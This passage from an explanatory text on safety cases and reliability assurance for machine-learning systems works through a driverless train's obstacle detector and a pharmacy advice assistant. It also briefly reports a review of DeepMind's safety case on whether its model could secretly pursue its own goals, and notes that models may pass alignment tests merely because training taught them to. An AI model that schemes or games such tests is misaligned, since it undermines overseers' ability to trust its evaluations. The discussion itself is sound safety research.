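With p at 0.001 and β at 5 percent, this is 5 × 10^−5 + 0.09 × 10^−5, or about 5.1 × 10^−5. This is about 50 times the limit, and almost all of it comes from the common cause. Halving each channel's miss rate, to one obstacle in 2,000, would only halve the excess. To meet the limit at that rate, no more than about 0.15 percent of the misses could have a common cause.

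Two channels that share no parts can still fail together, because some obstacles are difficult for both. Suppose 1 percent of obstacles are people in dark clothing at dusk, each channel misses a tenth of them, and neither misses anything else. Each channel then misses one obstacle in 1,000, as before. But both miss the same person in one of 100 such cases, even if their misses within this group are independent. The pair therefore misses one obstacle in 10,000, which is 100 times the limit.

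Testing whether the misses are independent takes as many encounters as testing the pair directly against the limit. The developer would have to show that the second channel misses at most one in 1,000 of the obstacles that the first has missed, which takes 3,000 such obstacles without the second channel missing any. The first channel misses only one in 1,000, so collecting 3,000 misses takes 3 million encounters.

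Joint tests can still refute independence with relatively few encounters. If the channels were independent, the chance of any double miss in 10,000 encounters would be only 1 percent, so even one would be a strong warning. But it would take about 60,000 encounters without a double miss to rule out a rate as high as in the 5 percent example.

The case for independence therefore has to come mainly from the design. Darkness and glare impair a camera but hardly affect radar. Separate computers, power supplies, training data and development teams remove other shared causes of failure. Engineers can show how the design deals with each remaining cause, such as a bend that hides the track from both sensors. Their list may be incomplete, so a claim that fewer than one miss in 1,000 is shared needs much better support than a claim that most misses are not shared.

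A second channel also adds false alarms. If each channel stops the train unnecessarily once in 100 hours, the pair does so about once in 50 hours. The voter, the component that combines the channels' reports, must also be extremely reliable, because its failures can cancel the benefit of both channels.

### The study of driverless freight trains

Peleska and colleagues apply this approach to a freight train in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*. Each detection module has two camera channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing. The module's voter reports an obstacle as soon as either channel detects one, uses the shorter distance if their estimates differ, and signals an error if the channels disagree for long. Three such modules feed a second voter, which stops the train unless all three agree.

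As described earlier, a module misses 0.16 percent of obstacles if each channel independently misses 4 percent. With two obstacles or degraded pictures a day, the three modules together fail dangerously at a rate of

(2/24) · 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10^−10 per hour

This rate is nearly 300 times lower than the limit of 10^−7 per hour for safety integrity level 3. The researchers conclude that such a system is already certifiable for freight trains at up to 120 km/h, even with cameras alone. With two modules instead of three, the rate would be about 2 × 10^−7 per hour, twice the limit.

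#### Classes of pictures

To check the error rate of the neural channel, the researchers divide its possible input pictures into classes. Two pictures belong to the same class if a chain of straight lines connects them through the space of all pictures and the network's answer stays the same, and stays equally right or wrong, all along the chain. Correctly detected obstacles, missed obstacles, wrongly labelled obstacles and false alarms belong to separate classes. The method starts with the training pictures and opens a new class whenever it cannot connect a picture to an existing one. This is difficult in practice because the pictures along the chain are blends of two photographs, and someone has to decide whether a half-faded person still counts as an obstacle.

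The researchers tried the method on handwritten digits because no public collection of railway obstacles existed. The digits 0, 1 and 2 stood for three kinds of obstacle, and the others for a clear track. The method found five main classes. The network missed an obstacle in 6 of the 60,000 training pictures, or 0.01 percent (their report misprints this as 0.1 percent), and in 52 of the 10,000 test pictures, or 0.52 percent. About three digits in ten counted as obstacles, so the network missed roughly 1.7 percent of the obstacles in the test. The researchers regard these results as evidence that the network is suitable for a freight train's detection system. The experiment shows that their program can find classes, but results on digits are little evidence of how well the network would detect obstacles on a track.

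#### The statistical test

The simplest test is to run the model on random pictures and count the misses. If the expected error rate is 4 percent, measuring it to within 0.1 percentage points with 99.9 percent confidence takes about 368,000 pictures. Peleska and colleagues consider this test insufficient, because pictures that look varied to a person may not exercise all the relevant parts of the network.

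Their alternative uses batches large enough to include every known error class at least once. They calculate the batch size for an invented case with ten types of obstacle and at most two on the track at a time, which makes 55 combinations. Each combination has three classes of missed obstacles and three of false alarms, so there are 330 error classes. About 12 in 100,000 pictures fall into any given class. It takes 52,617 pictures on average to include every class, and batches of 90,000 always did so in simulations. If 2 percent of the pictures in five such batches (450,000 pictures) are misses, the upper confidence limit for the miss rate is 2.09 percent.

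The test also limits how common unknown classes can be. In the simulations, an unknown class that contained one picture in 10,000 would have appeared in every batch, but one that contained one in 100,000 could be absent from a batch. The researchers therefore put the probability of an unknown class at no more than one in 100,000 and consider that acceptable. The zero-failure rule gives a similar limit of about 7 in a million for all unknown classes together.

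#### Assumptions that carry the result

An unknown class of that size adds little to the failures of a channel that already misses 4 percent of obstacles, but it matters a great deal if all six channels miss it. If one obstacle in 100,000 belonged to a kind that every channel missed, this alone would cause about 8 × 10^−7 dangerous failures an hour, eight times the limit.

The limit allows all six channels to miss the same obstacle only 1.2 times in a million. Since each channel misses 4 percent of obstacles, no more than about one in 33,000 of its misses may be common to all six. If 5 percent of its misses were common, the system would exceed the limit by a factor of about 1,700. Meeting the limit therefore depends much more on the channels' independence than on their 4 percent miss rate. Even channels that missed 10 percent of obstacles would meet it if they were independent.

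To check that two channels are independent, Peleska and colleagues propose finding the pixels that led each channel to its answer and testing statistically whether the two sets are related. If they are, the developer retrains the network or changes its structure. This is a sensible way to find channels that work too much alike, but two channels can use different pixels and still both miss a person hidden by glare. A test that finds no relation also cannot rule out one as small as one miss in 33,000.

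The researchers recognise bad weather as a common cause of failure across channels, but assume that at least one channel in a module will detect it. Fog should produce a series of identical pictures without shapes, and a snowstorm should look like random noise. The module then reports a failure, which can trigger an emergency stop. If one of the two daily events is a degraded picture, the system can be allowed to miss at most 2.4 in a million of these pictures, even if nothing else goes wrong. Thin fog that hides a distant person but leaves the signals visible might not trigger this check.

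They also point out that EN 50129, a European railway standard, accepts redundancy as protection only against random hardware faults, not against design faults or imperfect training. They therefore rely on ANSI/UL 4600 and ISO 21448 for the trained part. *Safety* likewise recommends redundancy for random mistakes, mainly in hardware. The study shows what six independent channels could achieve, but not that anyone has built them. Adding radar, laser or infrared sensors, as it suggests, would make independence easier to defend than using cameras alone.

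The design would also need far fewer false alarms than the invented test case assumes. If each of the six channels independently reported an obstacle in 2 percent of pictures of empty track, at least one would do so in about 11 percent of them. At ten pictures a second, that is about one false alarm every second, and the train could hardly move. The researchers suggest requiring only two of the three modules to agree once the channels improve, which would reduce unnecessary stops.

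### Filters that share the assistant's errors

System B's second channel might be a language model that reads each answer and blocks dangerous ones. Suppose the assistant alone makes one severe mistake per million queries, or 365 a year, and the filter catches 99 percent of the dangerous answers in a test set. If the filter caught the same share of the assistant's real mistakes, fewer than four a year would reach users. If it missed 30 percent of them, about 110 would.

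A filter can easily miss the assistant's errors if the developer builds it from the same model or a close relative. Both have learned from much the same text, so both may confuse the same two medicines or treat pounds as kilograms. Most of the assistant's severe errors are answers it would rate as correct, and a similar model is likely to rate them as correct too. An attacker's unusual phrasing may also work on both.

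The study of OpenAI's model specification described earlier gives some idea of how related models fail together. The majority of judges found that all five models failed on 9.7 percent of the disputed queries. If the models failed independently and equally often, each would have had to fail on about 63 percent of those queries to produce this result. The study did not test filters, so these figures do not estimate the overlap in system B.

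The developer has to measure how often the filter misses the assistant's own mistakes, because invented bad answers may be easier to recognise. If the filter catches all of 300 real severe answers, it probably misses no more than 1 percent of such answers. If the assistant gives one severe answer per million queries, collecting 300 from ordinary use would take about 300 million queries. A deliberate search is faster, but it may find different kinds of mistake from those users would encounter. A table of maximum doses or a pharmacist's review probably shares fewer errors with the assistant than a second language model does. At a million good answers a day, a filter that wrongly blocks one in 1,000 would block 1,000 of them daily.

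### A safe fallback

A monitor is useful only if the system can do something safe after an alarm. For a train, this usually means stopping, but hard braking can injure standing passengers, and a train should not stop in a burning tunnel.

If a fleet of 500 trains runs 5,000 hours per train each year, and each train has one false alarm every 50 hours, the fleet makes 50,000 unnecessary stops a year. If one stop in 50,000 seriously injures a passenger, that is one serious injury a year. At its limit, the same fleet would miss an obstacle only once in four years. The safeguard could therefore do more harm than the misses it prevents.

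A gentler fallback reduces this risk. After a doubtful alarm, system A could slow to 10 metres per second and send the picture to a remote operator, while a clear report of a person would still trigger full braking. But an operator who has dismissed 1,000 false alarms may dismiss a real one too. The connection can also fail, so the train should stop by itself if no answer arrives before it comes within stopping distance of the possible obstacle.

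For system B, the fallback might be a short message that refers the user to a pharmacist or an emergency number. This does little good if the pharmacy is closed for the night, so the developer should count unanswered urgent questions as possible harms, as well as lost service.

### Limiting what a text output can trigger

*Safety* points out that software can cause harm by controlling equipment directly or by giving people information they act on. If a pharmacy connects system B to its ordering system, a wrong sentence from B could cause the wrong medicine to be sent out before anyone has read the sentence.

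The pharmacy can let the assistant prepare orders but not submit them, restrict it to a list of permitted medicines, and cap the quantity. The software that receives the assistant's output has to enforce these limits, because an instruction in the query is not enough, as the unplanned internet access in Anthropic's hacking exercises showed. Permissions can also be wrong, so the pharmacy should regularly submit forbidden orders and check that the software rejects them.

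If a pharmacist takes 30 seconds to approve each order, 10,000 orders a day require about 83 hours of work, or roughly ten full-time pharmacists. The pharmacists will also approve some wrong orders, especially if nearly all the others are right. The pharmacy could have them check only unusual orders and hold the rest for an hour so that staff can cancel them, but a mistake in an ordinary-looking order would then probably go through.

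None of these limits protects a user who reads a lethal dose on the screen and takes it. System B still depends on the checks between the model and the screen for that risk.

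## Putting the evidence into an argument and keeping it valid

The developer of system A now has test results, records of searches, a few proofs and several safeguards. The developer still needs a safety case, a structured argument that explains, for example, how a clean test of the camera and a proof about the brakes together limit the number of missed obstacles, and on what assumptions.

### The parts of a safety case

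A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as "the camera misses at most one obstacle in 2,000". The context fixes where the claim applies and what its words mean, for example which railway line, in what weather, and what counts as an obstacle. The evidence might be a test in which the camera missed none of 8,800 obstacles. The inference is the reason this evidence supports the claim, here that the developer drew the obstacles at random from those on the line. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this link the argument in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A defeater is a reason to doubt any of these parts, for instance that half the recordings come from one sunny week.

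The context, evidence and inference in a safety argument can each be weak for different reasons. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, show this for a network that recognises pedestrians and a monitor that warns of unfamiliar inputs. The context is doubtful because nobody can define exactly which inputs are unfamiliar. The evidence is doubtful because such inputs are rare, so it is hard to measure how many of them the monitor catches. The inference is doubtful because unfamiliar inputs may cause only a small share of the failures, in which case even a perfect monitor would barely lower the failure rate. Burton and Herd suggest different remedies for different doubts. If nobody can say precisely what a pedestrian is, the developer can require the network to detect every obstacle, human or not. If it is unclear how much unfamiliar inputs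 add to the failure rate, the developer can run experiments to measure how often they lead to errors.

A safety case needs both numbers and reasons. A developer can calculate a confidence bound from 8,800 tests without a failure, but the calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Only an account of how the developer collected the recordings can support that assumption. Reasons are not enough either. Radar and cameras have different weaknesses, for example, but an assessor also needs to know whether one sensor misses one in ten of the obstacles that the other misses, or one in 1,000.

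Some researchers assign a probability to each step of the argument and calculate an overall confidence. Burton and Herd object that these probabilities are subjective. The calculation can still show how small doubts add up. If an assessor is 95 percent confident in each of ten steps, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 60 percent.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages. Engineers first determine which safety requirements the model must meet. They then translate these into measurable properties, collect and check data, train the model, verify it, and test it inside the complete system. After each stage, they write the matching part of the safety case. If verification fails, they may have to return to the data or even to the requirements.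 *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a pedestrian detector in a car's emergency braking system, shows the effort involved, as the AMLAS process produces 34 separate pieces of evidence.

In one example, Hawkins and colleagues translate "identify pedestrians at the crossing from 50 metres away" into a measurable requirement that the boxes the model draws around people be at most 10 percent larger than necessary. Somebody has to argue that a model with sufficiently tight boxes also makes the car safe. AMLAS covers only the model and assumes that the requirements from the system's safety analysis are correct, so the safety case for the whole vehicle has to justify them separately.

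### A one-page case for system A

Suppose system A now has a camera and a radar, and brakes if either reports an obstacle. The developer claims that the train overlooks at most one obstacle in a million when it runs by day on its regional line. An obstacle counts as overlooked if neither sensor reports it at least 270 metres ahead, the distance the train needs to stop from 20 metres per second. The developer divides this permitted rate among four causes.

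| Step | Misses per million obstacles | Support | Rests mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | at most 1.00 | A limit of 10^−7 per hour, with one obstacle every ten hours | Judgement for the limit, records for the frequency |
| Both sensors miss the same obstacle by coincidence | 0.25 | Each misses at most one in 2,000, based on 8,800 clean encounters | Tests |
| Both miss the same obstacle for a shared reason | 0.50 | Separate computers, training data and teams, and a countermeasure for each known shared cause | Design and judgement |
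| The train runs in thick fog and overlooks an obstacle | 0.10 | Weather records, and trials of the fog monitor and the radar | Tests |
| The voter or other equipment fails | 0.10 | A proof about the voter's program and failure records for the hardware | Design |
| Total | 0.95 | Addition | |

The fog figure is the product of three rates. One obstacle in 1,000 appears in thick fog, the fog monitor fails to stop the train in at most one in 100 such cases, and the radar alone then misses at most one obstacle in 100. The calculation uses four bounds from tests, for the camera, the radar, the monitor and the radar in fog. For all four to hold with 95 percent confidence, each bound p needs 4.4/p tests without a failure instead of 3.0/p. That is 8,800 encounters for each of the two main sensors, which can share recordings, and 440 trials each for the monitor and the radar in fog.

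The total is below the target, so the developer concludes that the risk of overlooked obstacles is acceptable. More than half of the total comes from the row for shared reasons, which no test supports. If the true figure for that row is three times the engineers' estimate, the train overlooks almost twice as many obstacles as the target allows. A complete safety case would also need branches for false alarms and for obstacles large enough to derail the train.

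### Three attacks on the case

The first defeater is wet leaves, which can halve the braking effect in autumn, so that a report at 270 metres comes too late. The developer can answer this with a design change that limits the train to 14 metres per second throughout the autumn and whenever the wheels slip. At that speed, the train stops within 259 metres even with half the braking effect. The speed limit becomes a new condition in the safety case, and someone has to check that the train's control software enforces it.

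The second concerns the recordings, which come from trains with drivers. A driver who sees children near the track sounds the horn, and they move away. Near a driverless train, they may stay longer. The developer can make system A sound its horn too, and can allow for some remaining difference. With 17,600 clean encounters instead of 8,800, the bound of one miss in 2,000 still holds for each sensor, as long as no kind of encounter becomes more than twice as common and the sensors do as well on each kind as before. The developer can find out whether people change their behaviour more than that only when driverless trains run.

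The third defeater is that the two sensors may share more misses than the engineers think. The developer replays all 250,000 encounters that the operator's 500 trains record in a year and finds no double miss. This puts the rate of double misses below 12 in a million, 24 times the 0.5 in the table. The design gives good reason to expect few shared misses, but it doesn't show whether the rate is 0.5 in a million or 5.

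The developer has to concede this point and give up the conclusion. The evidence supports a limit of about 12 overlooked obstacles in a million, so the train may not yet run without further protection. It could start running with an attendant at the front who can brake. The attendant would have to notice at least 92 percent of the obstacles that both sensors miss, but people who watch a reliable machine for months tend to stop paying attention. The developer therefore also needs evidence of how reliably attendants notice obstacles.

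### How an assessor judges a case

The assessor should be someone who does not profit from the release. One of the first things they should check is whether the tests represent real use. They can compare the sample with the line's weather records, and may ask for more winter recordings if only 88 of the 8,800 obstacles appeared in snow.

The assessor also needs a dated test plan and the results of every test, including those the developer abandoned. Suppose a system is exactly at its limit, so that it passes a test 5 percent of the time. A developer who quietly repeats the test with fresh samples has a 64 percent chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts, and the report of that pass will look the same as an honest one.

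A search for failures by the team that has to meet the release date is weaker evidence than one by outsiders with the same access and enough time, particularly if the outsiders found most of the faults planted beforehand. Finally, the developer should be able to name results that would change the conclusion. For system A, one double miss among the next 10,000 encounters would be enough. If the developer can't think of any such result, the argument probably doesn't depend on what the tests found.

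Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six independent reviewers spent about four person-months examining it. DeepMind had itself listed important defeaters but stated that the case would hold in the near future. The reviewers inferred that the company considered the remaining risks acceptable. They criticise it for neither quantifying these risks nor explaining why they were acceptable, and conclude that residual risks cannot be accepted while defeaters remain unresolved. Because of these unresolved defeaters, they did not try to assess how much confidence the overall claim deserved.

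The reviewers also found defeaters of their own. DeepMind had argued that an AI would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause severe harm, because ordinary oversight stops everyone else. As a counterexample, the reviewers cite the faulty software update that the security company CrowdStrike released in July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers even though nobody was hiding anything.

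The review has limits. The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, had little contact with DeepMind, and could not tell whether the company had used the document to decide on a release or only as research. They regard the gaps as typical of the field, and they praise DeepMind for publishing an argument explicit enough to challenge, which few companies have done.

A sound document is of little use if the person deciding on the release doesn't understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that this is becoming more likely, because companies are in a hurry and AI can write safety documents that look coherent. They propose that decision-makers write a short statement of what they do and don't understand, then show that they can explain, apply, challenge and revise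 the argument and predict its consequences. For system A, an assessor might ask the operations manager what happens to the total if the fog monitor fails twice as often. The correct answer is that the fog row doubles to 0.2 and the total rises above the limit. Barrett and colleagues designed such tests but have not yet given them to anyone.

### The dispute over safety cases for frontier models

People disagree about whether safety cases are possible yet for the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommended that companies write and share safety cases, and that governments consider using them to check compliance with future rules. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies a related idea. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence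 behind them, and government bodies have the power to verify what they report.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further in one respect by proposing that all developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls these an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

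In the same month, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that it is too early to talk about verifying safety cases for the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Companies' claims about this risk are too general to verify or disprove, no company's public claims cover all the important questions, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A model may do well on alignment tests because its training taught it to. Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to first produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Competitors could then copy what works, outside scientists could reach their own conclusions, and everyone could see which investigators do good work.

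The two positions are closer than they look, because OpenAI doesn't claim to have rigorous safety cases now. The more practical disagreement is about what to ask outsiders to do. Outsiders who check a company's argument step by step may overlook a danger the company never mentioned, while those who investigate freely may produce interesting findings that nobody connects to the release decision.

Cotra's objection is convincing for loss of control. It hardly affects system A, where "one obstacle in a million" is precise enough to be shown false. System B lies in between, because "at most one severe answer a year" is also a definite claim, but its developer cannot confirm it directly. An incomplete safety case can still be useful for such systems, as it was for DeepMind's reviewers, because it shows which steps of the argument are weak. It becomes harmful when a company or a regulator treats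 having the document as approval. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe the debate as being at an early stage, so the standards for such documents may still change a lot.

Companies have also begun to give outside investigators access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, says that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols include rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, which matter because an assessor who depends on the company for access has a reason to soften its criticism.

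### When the system changes

A safety case applies to one version of a system in one setting. Suppose system B's developer adds the sentence "keep answers under 50 words" to the instructions that accompany every query. The model's parameters don't change, but the system may now leave out the warning that children need a smaller dose. The 10,000 clean answers collected before the change no longer support a bound on the failure rate, because any query may now have a different chance of failure.

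If the developer records which evidence supports which claim, a change to the system doesn't mean redoing all the work. Suppose system A's developer retrains the camera model. The tests of the radar and the proof about the voter's program remain valid, but the engineers have to test the camera again. They also have to re-examine shared misses, since the retraining may have introduced a new cause of them. For instance, if the engineers used the radar to label the new training pictures, the camera model may have learned to miss whatever the radar misses.

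Replaying old recordings can restore part of the evidence quickly. If the new camera model detects every obstacle that the old one detected in the 250,000 recorded encounters, the rate of newly introduced misses is below 12 in a million. That is small compared with the camera's limit in the case, which is 500 in a million. This result holds only if the developer did not use those recordings for the retraining and they still resemble what the train encounters. The 250,000 encounters remain too few to show that shared misses stay within their limit.

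An assessor can also carry over some confidence from the old version to the new one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) develops Bayesian methods for this, which use partial knowledge of how the failure rates before and after a change are related. The same methods apply when an unchanged vehicle moves to a new environment. Suppose an assessor is 95 percent confident that the old version met its limit and 90 percent confident that the new one is no worse. The assessor can then be at least 85 percent confident that the new version meets the limit before it has run. The 90 percent needs its own justification. An update that improves average performance may still make it worse in one situation, so Burton and Herd want developers to show that improving one property has not unacceptably weakened another.

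Sometimes the owner of a system doesn't know that it has changed. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications use a language model that another company maintains and may update without notice. A pharmacy chain that builds its service on system B can ask for a fixed version in its contract and send the same few hundred test questions every day to detect changes. These questions would reveal a change in style or a common new error, but probably not a new error that occurs once in a million queries.

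### Releasing in stages

Some evidence comes only from use, so developers often release a system to a small group first. If system A's true miss rate were one in 10,000, it would miss 25 obstacles a year across 500 trains, but only one every two years across ten trains. The fault is equally bad, but the smaller release exposes far fewer people to it before anyone notices.

Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, a method by Bishop and colleagues that bases the size of each stage on the evidence so far. An assessor calculates a cautious lower limit on the chance that the system will complete the next stage without a failure. The operator expands only as far as that limit allows, and each failure-free stage improves the prediction for the next.

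A simplified calculation shows why this works. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident that system A is so good that it will practically never overlook an obstacle, and knows nothing about its miss rate otherwise. If the rate were very high, the train would probably have overlooked an obstacle already. If it were very low, a miss in the next stage would be unlikely. The worst case is a rate in between, which leads to these limits:

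| Length of the next stage | Highest chance of a miss during it |
|---|---|
| One-tenth of the clean record so far | 0.4% |
| As long as the clean record so far | 2.6% |
| Ten times as long as the clean record so far | 7.3% |

The percentages are the same whether the clean record consists of 1,000 encounters or a million, so an operator who accepts a risk of 2.6 percent per stage can double the record each time. Staging makes it more likely that a bad system fails while few trains are running, but it does not change the 10 percent chance that the system is worse than hoped. The result also depends on the 90 percent figure, which would be hard to justify for a new image network. Each stage must also resemble the one before, because ten trains on a quiet branch line provide little evidence about a busy line.

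The early stages of a release give little warning of very rare failures. If system B's developer releases a new version to 1 percent of users for 30 days, that version answers 300,000 queries. Even if none of those answers is severe, the failure rate could still be one in 100,000, which would mean ten severe answers a day after full release. The trial is long enough to catch common faults, but the developer needs other evidence to show that the system meets the limit on severe answers.

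### Updating estimates for each situation

Once a system is in use, every encounter adds evidence, but adding it all to one total can hide a problem. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method that keeps a separate estimate for each combination of conditions, such as fog at dawn. Each estimate starts from a neutral assumption, equivalent to having seen one success and one failure. After r successes and s failures, the estimated success rate is

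(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The method also gives the share of the estimate that still depends on the starting assumption, 2/(r + s + 2). If the system is unsure about the conditions, it divides the evidence between them. With an 80 percent chance of rain, a missed person counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather. The overall rate is the average of the separate estimates, weighted by how often each situation occurs.

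The researchers tested the method on a modern object detector and a large public collection of driving pictures.

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Share due to the starting assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.01% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.05% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.5% |
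| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 8.3% |

The overall rate of 65.3 percent is not useful for judging detection in fog at dawn or dusk, even though it looks very certain. The estimate for those conditions rests on 22 people, some of whom may have appeared in the same picture. Even if all 22 were independent, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 45 percent, a wide range that is still far below the rate on clear days. Herd and colleagues suggest restricting use in such conditions or collecting more data there first. They counted people in single pictures, and many of those people were probably small and distant, so the figures are not miss rates per encounter like those for system A.

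The method depends on recording the conditions correctly. Suppose 1 percent of the people from clear days are wrongly recorded under fog at dawn or dusk. By the formula above, the estimated detection rate for that fog doubles from 25 to about 51 percent, and the share due to the starting assumption falls from 8.3 to 3 percent, so the estimate is wrong but looks more certain. Herd and colleagues also tested mislabelled conditions and are less worried, because they found that such errors mainly blur the differences between situations. In rare and dangerous conditions, however, that blurring can hide the weakness the method is meant to reveal. System A's developer should have a person check the weather label of every encounter in a rare situation, which is feasible because there are few of them.

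### Deciding in advance when to stop

Burton and Herd recommend procedures for restricting or halting a system when new evidence contradicts the assumptions in its safety case. The system may return to full service once the developer has a convincing new argument. Evidence can also justify loosening a restriction, but only after the developer has reassessed the whole case.

The developer should set the thresholds before release, because after an accident everyone involved has a reason to call it an exception. A fleet of 500 trains like system A, operating at its limit, overlooks one obstacle every four years on average. A sensible rule might be to reduce speed and investigate after one overlooked obstacle, and to withdraw the trains after two within a year. A fleet at the limit would overlook two or more in fewer than 3 percent of years, and a fleet ten times worse in about 71 percent, though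 people may already have died by the time the second is overlooked.

Misses by a single sensor give an earlier warning. If the camera misses one obstacle in 2,000, the fleet records about 125 such misses a year, and the radar reports nearly all of these obstacles. A threshold of 160 a year would rarely cause a false alarm, and if the camera's miss rate doubled, the fleet would reach it in less than eight months. Someone has to check the recordings, because the radar may have reported an obstacle that wasn't there. This count can't reveal an increase in obstacles that both sensors miss. To detect those misses, the operator needs reports from passengers, track workers and the police, and regular inspections of the trains for damage.

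The incident records have to be detailed enough to use. Ideally, according to Salako and Muhammad, they would cover every decision, along with the software version, the conditions and the input data. Without the version number, a developer can't tell whether ten misses came from the current model or from one the company replaced in March.

For system B, the developer might switch off all dose answers after a single confirmed severe answer, until someone has found the cause. But most people who receive a wrong dose will never report it, and some won't know that the answer was wrong. If only one severe answer in five leads to a report, the first report will arrive after about five severe answers. The developer should therefore also have pharmacists check a new random sample of dose answers every week.
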